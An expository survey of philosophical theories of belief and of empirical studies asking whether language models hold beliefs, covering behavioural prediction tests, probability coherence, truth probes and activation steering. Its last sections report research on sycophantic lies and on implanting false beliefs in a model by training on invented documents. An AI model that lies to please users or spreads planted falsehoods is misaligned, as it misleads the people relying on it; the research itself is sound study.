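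### Other accounts of what makes a state a belief

Dispositionalists hold that to believe that p is to have a suitable set of dispositions. In Robert Stalnaker's well-known 1984 formulation, believing that p is being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if p and one's other beliefs were true. Narrow dispositionalists count only dispositions to behave and to enter other mental states, for example by drawing a conclusion. Wide dispositionalists also count dispositions to have conscious experiences. If Ann believes that there is milk in the fridge, she is disposed to go there for milk, to infer that she needn't buy any, and to feel surprised if she finds none.

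According to interpretivists, a system has the beliefs that best predict and make sense of its behaviour. Daniel Dennett called the method for finding these beliefs the intentional stance. An observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Dennett held that a system whose behaviour this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

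Thermostats are an obvious difficulty for this view. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses Dennett's remark that we can adopt the intentional stance towards a thermostat. In its example, the thermostat closes its switch because it perceives that the temperature is below 65 degrees and wants it to be 65. The proposed remedy is a "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different stimuli, and no single chemical mechanism explains all of these and nothing else. Describing the animal as seeking food therefore brings together facts that a physiological description would leave separate. One simple mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so ascribing beliefs to it adds nothing.

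Representationalists hold that to believe that p is to have an inner representation with the content that p and the right causal powers. In 1987, Fodor required that a believer's states be capable of truth or falsity, that they have causal powers, and that the generalisations of everyday psychology be largely true of them. A map can be true or false, but a map in a drawer is not a belief, because it does not influence what its owner concludes or does.

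Teleological accounts, which Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed in the 1980s, add a condition about a state's history. The function of a heart is to pump blood because hearts that did so helped earlier animals survive. Likewise, on these accounts, a state is a belief about rain because selection or learning gave it the function of guiding action when it is raining. A perfect copy of Ann that came together by chance a minute ago would behave as she does, but on a strict teleological account it would have no beliefs yet.

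These accounts differ in how far they depart from functionalism. Narrow dispositionalism is one way of specifying the functional role, and a representationalist may add only that the states that realise the role must be representations. Wide dispositionalism and teleological accounts require more than a pattern of present causes and effects, so they go beyond functionalism unless the role can include feelings and history.

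### What the accounts imply for language agents

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) applies most of these accounts to language agents, which consist of a language model and a surrounding program that stores observations, goals and plans as text. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character's observations go into a memory file. The program uses a language model to score these memories for importance, retrieve relevant ones, draw general conclusions and write a plan for the next day. One character started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked them which activities they would like and used their answers to plan the party.

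Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs according to narrow dispositionalism and interpretivism, because the character acts as someone who wanted the party would act. For representationalism, they look to the sentences in the memory file, which can be true or false and affect what the character does. They also think common-sense functionalism implies that the agents have beliefs more or less directly, since the developers designed the stored sentences to work as beliefs and desires do in everyday psychology. Psychofunctionalists may disagree, because the agents work so differently from humans internally. According to wide dispositionalism, an agent that is not conscious can be at most a borderline believer.

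This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of accounts suggests, because narrow dispositionalism, interpretivism and common-sense functionalism all give great weight to the same behaviour and so are not independent. The stored text also needs more scrutiny than the party does. A sentence in a file plays the role of a belief only if the program retrieves it when it is relevant and the model then relies on it. If the file contained the sentence "The party is on Friday" but the model kept planning for Thursday, the sentence would be more like a forgotten diary entry.

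The same problem arises for desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify a desire with a stored sentence stating that the character desires something. A person who accepts such a sentence has a belief about her own desires, and that belief could be wrong. The stored sentence amounts to a desire only if it leads the agent to pursue the goal. In Smallville it apparently did, but that result depended on the files, program and model together, so it does not automatically extend to a chatbot that keeps no notes.

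### Looking inside or only at behaviour

Philosophers who discuss group agents have had to decide whether a system's inner workings matter to what it believes. Two principles express the disagreement:

- **Functionalist principle:** a system has propositional attitudes if and only if it has states with the appropriate functional profiles.
- **Interpretivist principle:** a system has propositional attitudes if and only if an ideal interpreter would successfully predict its behaviour by ascribing those attitudes to it.

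The ideal interpreter knows all the facts about the system's behaviour and can process them without limit, so her ignorance cannot make an ascription true or false. She doesn't need to know what produces the behaviour, but the functionalist does, because a state's functional profile, the full specification of its role, includes its causal relations to the system's other states.

A person's skull roughly separates behaviour from inner workings, but a group has no comparable physical boundary. On one proposal, a member's action counts as the group's outward behaviour only if it engages with something outside the group. Putting books back on the shelves would then be behaviour of a library team, while the members' discussions about where the books should go would be part of its inner workings. Without some such boundary, an interpreter could use the minutes and discussions as evidence of behaviour,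 and the two principles would hardly differ. The boundary is especially important when two committees have the same members.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block 1981) describes a machine that separates the principles more sharply. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. Each time an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking before the conversation started.

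Nobody could build this machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation takes about a hundred of them. This gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair reply to anyone who defines intelligence or belief by behaviour. It does not stop us from using behaviour as evidence. If no real machine could store all the answers, then a real machine that conversed well about anything would have to produce its replies in some more economical way, and we could investigate whether that way involved beliefs.

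Block's conclusion is about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason, so showing that the machine has no beliefs takes another step. Suppose the interrogator types that it is raining, and the machine later advises her to take an umbrella because a programmer wrote that line for that exact conversation. The machine keeps track of its place in the list, but it has no record of the rain that combines with a separate goal of keeping her dry, as a belief about rain and a desire to be helpful would. On the functionalist principle, it lacks these attitudes. An ideal interpreter, however, could predict its replies very well by ascribing Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it.

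In 1983, Christopher Peacocke gave an example against Dennett's view. A computer on Mars calculates what a brainless human body should do and controls its nerves by radio, so that the body behaves like an ordinary person. We can predict its behaviour from the intentional stance as well as we can predict anyone's, but Peacocke thinks the body is a marionette without beliefs. A functionalist can explain that it lacks beliefs because it has no inner states that play the role of belief. But if the computer had states that interacted as beliefs and desires do, the functionalist would have to count the body and computer together as a believer. The radio link would not prevent this, since Block had already argued that a person could remain connected to her own brain by radio.

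Interpretivists have tried to limit which things their method applies to. Bruno Mölder argues that everyday psychology already contains such limits, since we use it to attribute beliefs to people but not to tables or lecterns. He thinks that it does not cover a body with an empty head either. This excludes the marionette, but we have to know that its head is empty, so outward behaviour is no longer enough to decide whether something has beliefs. It is also unclear how the limit applies to new cases. People already talk about what companies and chatbots believe, and an interpretivist would need a reason to count this talk as part of everyday psychology or to dismiss it as a figure of speech.

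Christian List and Philip Pettit, who defend the existence of group agents, rely on conditions of rationality instead. An agent's attitudes must track the facts and fit together, and its actions must follow from those attitudes. These conditions exclude humanity as a whole. Ascribing to humanity an intention to warm the planet lets us predict some of what it does, but it also closes coal plants. Deborah Tollefsen adds that an agent must use language that others can interpret. These requirements reduce the number of groups that count as agents, but they don't exclude the marionette or a robot controlled by a complete table of responses, because both act rationally and speak intelligibly.

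Functionalists have good reason to require inner states, because of the table of responses, but the Martian example is a good reason not to require that those states be human. This leaves a role that many mechanisms could play, in which information acquired in one way can combine with other information and with different goals. The role is still vague. A Martian who relied heavily on stored answers would fall somewhere between us and Block's machine, and we would need to know how flexibly it could use those answers.

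### One belief and four systems

We can compare the accounts by applying them to a single belief, that the village hall is cold. A thermostat in the hall turns on the heating when the temperature falls below 18 degrees. One user tells Block's machine that the hall is cold, and another tells the same thing to a chatbot with no tools or stored notes. The three-person committee that runs the hall reads a complaint, votes that the hall is cold and records this in its minutes.

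In the table, "open" means that the answer depends on evidence about the particular system. A conditional answer without "open" means that the remaining disagreement is about what belief requires.

| Account | Thermostat | Lookup-table machine | Chatbot | Three-person committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense functionalism | No: its state does not interact with other beliefs and desires | No: it retrieves replies without drawing inferences | Open: does a state carry the information into varied inferences and replies? | Open: does the recorded view combine with the committee's other views and goals? |
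| Psychofunctionalism, based on human psychology | No | No | Open, but doubtful: its processes would have to match human ones in the relevant respects | Open, but doubtful for the same reason |
| Narrow dispositionalism | Yes only on very permissive versions | Yes if dispositions to reply are enough; no if it must also draw inferences | Open: are its dispositions consistent enough? | Open: would it act on the view in other situations? |
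| Wide dispositionalism | No | At most borderline unless it is conscious | Open: at most borderline unless it is conscious | Open: at most borderline unless the committee itself is conscious |
| Interpretivism | No if a simple mechanical explanation does as well | Yes, unless there are limits on what the method applies to | Open: does ascribing the belief predict its replies well? | Open: do its decisions make sense as those of one rational agent? |
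| Representationalism | No: its signal does not work as a belief in everyday psychology | No: it contains sentences but does not use them as beliefs | Open: does it have an inner representation with the right effects? | Open: do the minutes, or something else, guide what it does? |
| Teleological accounts | No, unless a designer's purpose is enough | No, unless the programmers' purposes are enough | Open: did training give a state the function of tracking such facts? | Open: did selection or learning give its records that function? |

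The representationalist denies that the lookup-table machine believes the hall is cold. This may seem surprising, since the machine contains an enormous number of sentences that can be true or false and that affect what it prints. But it contains conversations in which someone says the hall is warm as well as ones in which someone says it is cold, and it does not rely on either sentence more than the other when drawing conclusions. The committee's minutes are a better candidate for a belief, but only if its members and staff consult them. If the treasurer pays for more heating because of the recorded vote, the record has one of the effects we would expect of a belief.

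The chatbot's training complicates the teleological answer. Tracking facts about the world may have helped the model predict text and give replies that people preferred. If so, training could have given some inner states the function of tracking those facts. But training might also have favoured states that track only what people tend to write. A teleologist would have to find out which states contributed to success in training, and why, before attributing the belief about the hall.

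## Whether language models behave as believers do

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman state an interpretivist test for language models. Under this test, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions sufficiently well by supposing that it is rational and has them.

A single reply cannot show what, if anything, a language model believes. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the village hall is cold, and it advises her to bring a coat. This advice fits a belief that the hall is cold and a desire that the user be comfortable, but it also fits a belief that coats are in fashion and a desire that she look smart. An interpreter can distinguish these hypotheses only by looking at further replies, such as whether the chatbot also suggests turning up the heating. The interpreter must also keep each hypothesis fixed during the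 test, because revising it after every surprising reply would leave no prediction to check.

The test therefore requires one set of beliefs and desires to explain many different responses. It does not specify how accurate the predictions must be.

### A hidden degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They described a case to a model, such as a patient who might have kidney disease, and got sixteen responses about it, each with a different prompt. If the model has a view about the patient, that view should affect all sixteen responses. An observer who has seen some of them should then be able to estimate the view and predict the others.

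The researchers represent the view by a hidden variable z between 0 and 1. They read z as the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease, or more generally that the answer to the unknown question is yes. The observer has to infer z from the responses.

Without further restrictions, this would be too easy. If z can be related to the responses in any way whatever, a single number can encode any behaviour. Its digits could simply list the answers, so that 0.0110… meant no to the first question, yes to the second and third, and no to the fourth. Such a number would fit a model that answered at random. Smolin and Wilder therefore require a simple relation between z and each yes-or-no decision:

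logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

Here logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)), the natural logarithm of the odds for a probability z, and aⱼ = 1 means that in decision j the model picks the option that suits a yes, such as screening the patient. The number αⱼ reflects how readily the model picks that option, and βⱼ reflects how sharply its choices respond to z. The researchers estimate both from one set of cases and make their predictions about another.

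Because βⱼ is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes the choice more likely (the monotonicity restriction). The formula therefore could not fit a model that screened patients when z was 10% or 60% but not when it was 30%. Smolin and Wilder also assume that the responses are independent once z is fixed, so z has to account for all correlation between them. To give z a scale, they assume that the probabilities a model states equal z on average.

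They used 500 cases in each of three domains. The first was screening for chronic kidney disease, with patient profiles from a US health survey. The second was Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who is a werewolf. The model read the transcript of a game between other language models, as one player would have seen it, and decided whether to vote out a particular player. In the third domain, the model read about two versions of a social science experiment and predicted whether the first would produce a higher average response than the second.

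Three of the sixteen prompts asked the model how likely the event was, to be answered with a number, a phrase such as "somewhat likely", or a range of probabilities. The other thirteen asked for decisions. One gave no special instructions, and the remaining twelve presented four decisions in three framings each. In the threshold framing, the model was supposed to act if the probability was at least, say, 20%. In the betting framing, it could accept or decline a bet with given payoffs. In the cost framing, it had to weigh a missed case against a false alarm.

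### From a stated probability to a bet

Suppose a model states that a patient has a 60% chance of having kidney disease. It then considers a bet that gains two points if she has the disease and loses one point if she doesn't. The expected gain is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points

so a model that simply wants more points should accept. In general, a bet that gains r points or loses one breaks even when the probability is 1/(r + 1). The experiment used four values of r. The table shows what each bet is worth at 60%, and also at 15%, where the answer depends on the payoff.

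| Gain if the patient has the disease | Break-even probability | Expected gain at 60% | Expected gain at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 33.3% | 0.8 | −0.55 |
| 4 points | 20% | 2.0 | −0.25 |
| 9 points | 10% | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 19 points | 5% | 11.0 | 2.0 |

At 60%, the model should accept all four bets, and at 15% only the last two. The other framings should lead to matching choices. At 60%, for instance, the model should screen the patient if the threshold is one third, or if missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy person.

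The formula allows for some randomness in these choices. For bets and similar decisions, Smolin and Wilder also use a version that includes the break-even probability τ:

logit Pr(accept) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Let α be 0 and β be 2. A degree of belief of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5, and a break-even probability of one third to odds of 0.5. The ratio of these odds is 3, so the odds of accepting are 3² = 9, a probability of 90%.

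Suppose the model nearly always turns this bet down when it has stated 60%. It might have no stable view about the patient, or it might have one but demand more confidence before betting than the payoffs justify. If it behaved as though the break-even probability were 70%, the formula would give it a 29% chance of accepting at 60% and a 75% chance at 80%. An observer who had seen how it responded to such bets in other cases could predict both rates. Smolin and Wilder therefore ask separately whether one state explains a model's responses and whether the model turns that state into choices as instructed.

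### How well one number predicts

The experiment covered nine models, including Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The observer first inferred z from the three reports of likelihood and predicted all thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. The predictions were judged partly by the concordance index, the proportion of pairs of cases they put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, the index was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in responses. Less capable models scored much lower. Their choices tended to move in the right direction as z rose, but only weakly and noisily. The strongest models' choices came closer to switching at a definite value of z.

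In these tests, the observer had already seen the model make the same kinds of decision in other cases. Smolin and Wilder then removed this advantage by fitting the formula to two framings and predicting choices in the third, or doing the same with domains. They also changed both at once, for example by fitting the formula to thresholds and costs in medicine and Werewolf and then predicting bets on social science experiments. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked the choices almost perfectly and accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation. For the less capable models, the predictions were much less accurate than before.

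The researchers found no detectable improvement in the predictions when they added a second hidden variable, which should have helped if a model had one view governing what it says and another governing how it bets. Replacing the simple formula with more flexible curves made no detectable difference either. For the best models, the single number stated in reply to a direct question was enough to recover over 90% of the predictive performance above chance.

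A model that badly misjudged which patients were ill could still score well if its bets and screening recommendations matched its misjudgements. People with false beliefs are predictable in the same way.

The comparison between strong and weak models is slightly uneven because the researchers kept only cases where they could read all sixteen answers. They kept every case for GPT-5.6 Terra but only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. This probably does not explain the whole gap, since Gemma 3 4B lost no cases in the other two domains.

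### Framing effects and incoherent probabilities

Earlier results were less favourable. Several studies found that models made contradictory choices when researchers described the same problem in different ways. A 2025 paper by Pal and colleagues concluded that models do not bet in line with their confidence. Other studies found that the probabilities models state can break the rules of probability. There is evidence that these problems shrink in stronger models, though some remain.

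Smolin and Wilder looked for framing effects by estimating the degree of belief at which each model switched choices. A threshold of one third, a bet at two to one and a missed case that counts double should all produce a switch at the same point. Weaker models often switched at different points, and they typically needed more confidence to bet. The published comparison covers Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, and its framing effects were largely absent. Smolin and Wilder do not assume that the weaker models' caution was irrational, since a person who dislikes risk might also turn down a bet that is favourable on average.

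A subtler mismatch can occur even when a model's bets go in the right direction. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked them to choose an action. The researchers knew the true diagnoses. If the stated probability captures everything the model has to go on, also knowing its action should not help predict the diagnosis. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability of illness to each of a hundred patients. If the ones it decides to treat are ill more often than the others, its decisions reflect information that the stated probability leaves out.

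Yamin and colleagues tested several families of models on diagnostic tasks from four medical settings and found such leftover information. The stated probabilities were therefore imperfect summaries, though the gap was fairly small for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check on z itself and found that, for highly capable models, the average violation was below 5% relative to how common the outcome was.

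A model that stated random probabilities and acted at random would pass this test, because its actions would contain no information about anyone's health. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the model's choices shift systematically as its stated probability changes. Smolin and Wilder's monotonicity restriction comes from this condition. Together, the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for the model's observable behaviour to match that of some nearly rational agent who really has the stated degrees of belief.

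Another check is whether a model's probabilities obey the rules of probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose exactly one of two events must occur, and an agent gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.5. It should be willing to pay 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if the first occurs, and 0.5 for a similar ticket on the second. It pays 1.1 in total and gets back 1 whichever event occurs. An agent is open to a Dutch book only if its probabilities break a basic rule, in this case that the probabilities of the two events add up to 1.

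Filbry and colleagues took questions about future events, such as whether a forthcoming Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, and asked models for the probabilities of related events. A model should not, for instance, rate a score of at least 95% as more likely than a score of at least 90%. The researchers asked for these probabilities both in separate chats and in a single chat. Coherence in a single chat is a weaker achievement, since the model can take its earlier answers into account. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier research in which larger models broke logical and probabilistic rules less often than smaller ones.

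Filbry and colleagues also tested how models revise their probabilities as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule determines how far each new result should raise or lower the probability of a hypothesis. In one task, a model had to identify an invented type of protein by choosing experiments and seeing their results. The researchers made up new proteins and measurements for each round so that the model could not rely on remembered facts. Models generally violated the rule when they answered without first reasoning at length. Modern reasoning models computed the exact probabilities in the simpler version and stayed consistent over more than ten results. In versions too complex for an exact solution, they came close to the right answer if they could run code.

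A single number can predict a model's responses well even though the probabilities that models state can break the rules of probability. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 0.6 in one chat and the chance of no rain at 0.5 in another. These add up to 1.1, and even an error this small lets a bookmaker exploit the model with a Dutch book. But if an observer took the model's degree of belief in rain to be 0.55, the implied probabilities would be within 0.05 of the model's answers both times, and Smolin and Wilder's method allows for noise of this sort.

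People are incoherent in all these ways too. Their answers depend on the wording of the question, and the probabilities they assign often don't add up. If belief required perfect coherence, hardly anyone would believe anything. But neither the rules of probability nor Goldstein and Lederman's test specifies how much incoherence a believer can show.

### What successful prediction establishes

An interpretivist has good grounds to say that the most capable of these models had degrees of belief about the patients, players and experiments, because a single hypothesis predicted many of their responses, including kinds the observer had not seen before. The hypothesis also included something like a desire, but most of that came from the payoffs, costs or thresholds specified in the prompts. The results support the claim that a model has a view about the patient and tends to do what the user asks,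 but they are little evidence of what it might want without instructions.

Even interpretivists face a complication. A hospital could program a calculator to compute a single risk score from a patient's age and medical history and use that score to answer all sixteen prompts about kidney disease. The calculator's answers would fit the formula better than any language model's, which raises the question of whether interpretivists must say that the calculator believes the patient is ill.

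Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish two versions of interpretivism. On the pure version, a system has beliefs if we can interpret it as having them, so the calculator would count as a very limited believer. The supplemented version adds further conditions. Dennett's condition is that ascribing beliefs must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. The calculator fails this condition, as a thermostat does, because one simple rule explains everything it does. We have no similarly short rule for a language model that can both follow a game of Werewolf and forecast survey results, so successful transfer between domains is better evidence of belief than a high score within one.

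A functionalist who requires inner states cannot yet draw the interpretivist's conclusion, because z is a quantity in the observer's statistics and nobody found it inside a model. Each of the sixteen prompts repeated the case and asked the model to reason before answering, so the model may have formed a new estimate each time. The estimates may have agreed because it processed the same information in similar ways. In the ordinary case, by contrast, Ann sees the rain once, and the resulting belief leads her to take an umbrella and cancel a picnic. The functionalist could still say that each response came from its own short-lived belief, but she would then need evidence that some state in each run carried the estimate and influenced the choice.

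The behaviour does give her some reason to expect such a state, since no real model could work like Block's table of conversations. But the experiment does not identify the mechanism. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) therefore examines models' internal representations as well as their dispositions to act.

Smolin and Wilder conclude that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting highly capable models, but they decline to settle which characteristics would justify using the word. They grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They also leave open whether belief needs a particular kind of inner state, and warn that whatever makes models predictable may work quite differently from human belief.

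Their test also covers only a small part of what beliefs do. Each case involves one unknown with two possible values, and each prompt asks for a single judgement or decision about it. A doctor who believes that a patient has kidney disease will not only recommend screening or accept a bet, but also avoid certain painkillers, expect particular results from a blood test, and reconsider if the results are normal. Her belief combines with others and continues to guide her over weeks of treatment. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that researchers have not yet shown whether ascribing beliefs to models predicts their behaviour equally well beyond one-off decisions.

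## Whether language models have inner states that play the role

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief from its replies, without examining the processing behind them. A functionalist who requires inner states also needs to know whether something inside the model responds to information, combines with other states and influences what the model does. Researchers can investigate this far more directly in a language model than in a person. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they can read every number in the network, change any of them, and rerun the model from exactly the same condition.

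### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer alters the list, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens, and the model uses the last token's final list to predict the next token. These lists are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small Meta model, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Unlike the weights, activations last only while the model processes a text. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the weights could store something like standing beliefs, and that activations would be the occurrent beliefs.

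A probe is a separate and much simpler program that tries to read one piece of information from the activations. To build a truth probe, researchers run many true and false sentences through the model, record the activations at the last token, and fit a formula such as

Pr(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the list of activations for a sentence, μ is the average list, and w is a list of numbers that the researchers adjust until the formula classifies the sentences well. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a probability. The probe's only input is the activations. If the probe also works on new sentences, w gives a direction in the space of activations along which true and false sentences differ, which researchers call a truth direction.

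A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. Othello-GPT is a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. They used probes to predict from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the activations might have contained only the list of moves, and the probe might have computed the board from that. So the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. This is much better evidence that the model itself was keeping track of the board.

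### How a probe can succeed without tracking truth

Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. The first, x, is 1 if a sentence pairs a city with its own country and −1 if it doesn't. The second, y, is 1 if the sentence doesn't contain "not" and −1 if it does. Researchers train a probe only on sentences without "not", and the probe learns to output "true" whenever x is positive.

| Sentence | x | y | Actually | Probe's answer |
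|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | true | true |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | false | false |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | −1 | false | true |
| Paris is not in Australia | −1 | −1 | true | false |

The probe correctly classifies every sentence of the kind it was trained on but misclassifies every negated one. It has learned which names go together, and in its training data the sentences that paired those names happened to be the true ones.

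More varied training would not help, because no probe of this type can classify all four sentences correctly. The probe outputs "true" when ax + by + c is positive, for some fixed a, b and c. To get both true sentences right, it needs a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. To get both false ones right, it needs −a + b + c < 0 and a − b + c < 0, which gives c < 0, a contradiction. But if a later layer multiplied x by y and stored the result as a third number, a probe could use that number to classify all four correctly.

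Something similar happens in real models. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true sentence above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on such sentences. On negated sentences, however, probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, meaning they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds well, which suggests that the model computes whether a sentence is true only after it computes simpler features of the sentence.

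Early researchers did not always check for this. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported accurate truth probes in 2023, but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added some later that year, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labelling sentences as true or false by looking for a feature that takes opposite values for a sentence and its negation. That method was fragile too, because other properties, such as being true in some imaginary world, follow the same pattern. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used more varied sentences and added interventions, but still found signs that the truth direction for sentences about cities shifts when the sentences contain "not".

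### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein responded to these failures by proposing four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

The accuracy condition applies to questions that the model should be able to answer. If a probe indicates that the model takes Paris to be in Australia as often as in France, whatever the probe has found cannot explain why the model is good at geography. This condition captures the input side of the functional role, where evidence of rain tends to cause the belief that it is raining. The match is imperfect, because someone brought up on false textbooks still has beliefs, even if they are false. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this imperfection because it is much easier to check whether a model's views are true than whether they are reasonable given its training.

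To be coherent, the readings must agree with one another and extend to logical combinations of sentences. A probe fails if it classifies "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false. It also fails if it works for two sentences separately but not for a sentence that joins them with "and". Coherence captures the relations between beliefs, such as the tendency to draw conclusions from them and avoid contradictions.

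Uniformity requires one method of reading the representation to work for every subject. A model would fail if it marked truth in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for numbers. This requirement is less closely connected to the functional role. A belief should be available for reasoning about any subject, and a common format might help with that, but multiple realisability allows different states to play the same role even within one system. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because researchers need it to discover what a model believes about questions whose answers they don't already know. They grant that a model without it could still have beliefs in some sense, though it would have no single belief-like representation.

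The last condition is use, meaning that the model must rely on the representation when producing its output. Suppose a model advises someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella and not a newspaper. Researchers then shift its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the representation was guiding its advice. If systematic changes like this make no difference, the probe has found information that the model does not use. This condition covers the output side of belief's role, where beliefs and desires together produce behaviour. Use is hard to test because behaviour also depends on desires. A model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would use the same true belief to say opposite things.

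### Whether truth has a single direction

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao and colleagues found that more capable models represent truth more consistently across a sentence and its negation. But a truth direction covers only some kinds of sentence. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain sentences about cities also worked for two such sentences joined by "and", but did much worse on sentences that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Even a probe trained to count over two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, although one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Probes worked well on arithmetic equations with one operation and poorly on those with two or three.

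The truth direction also depended on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual sentence, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. Different ways of asking for an assessment gave similar directions. The model may represent truth differently when it has to judge a sentence than when it only processes one, or the probe may partly detect the answer the model is about to give. The experiments covered only models with about 2 to 9 billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

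*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and a wider range of statements, including definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, claims about fiction, and descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one of these types worked well on the others. This seems to be strong evidence of uniformity, but the probes may be tracking which statements are acceptable in their context, and not what the model takes the world to be like. The true statements included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which a person can accept as correct about *The Lord of the Rings* without believing that Frodo existed. The ethical examples included "I told the jury the correct information", which counted as true because the behaviour is right.

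The same probes failed on two other tests. In one, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with an invented biography in which the user claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a sycophantic lie. The probes detected such lies barely better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55). However, a student who learns that a mathematician disagrees with her may sincerely change her mind. If the model did something similar, its new answer was not a lie, and the probes were right not to flag it.

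In the other test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements counted as lies here, because the user expected false ones. A probe for literal truth should therefore have scored near 0, and one for whether the model was meeting the user's expectations should have scored near 1. The score was again about 0.55, so the probes did not reliably track either.

Ying and colleagues nevertheless trained a single probe that worked on all the types of data together. They conclude that models have truth directions of varying generality, from some that work across many domains to others that work in only one. To see which a model uses, they altered the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it answered 1,024 factual questions. On average, changes along the specialised directions raised the probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by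 about 5%, and changes along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects were small and seldom reversed an answer, but they suggest that the representation that best meets the uniformity condition may not be the one the model uses to recall facts.

### Facts that researchers implant

Another approach is to give a model a new belief and see whether that belief behaves like its existing ones. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues took 24 false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and tried to make Llama-3.3-70B believe each of them. They compared stating the claim persuasively in the prompt, editing the weights associated with particular facts, and training the model further on about 40,000 invented documents. These documents, which included news articles and textbook passages, took the claim for granted and were mixed with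 an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The researchers then gave the models tasks to which the claim was only indirectly relevant. For the cake example, they asked for a program to control a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models generally relied on the false claim if they had trained on the documents or read the claim in the prompt. Editing the weights directly worked poorly. A functionalist would look for this kind of evidence, because one piece of information affected several conclusions and actions. But it probably overstates the models' consistency. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false claim, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers, which we would expect from a model without a definite view.

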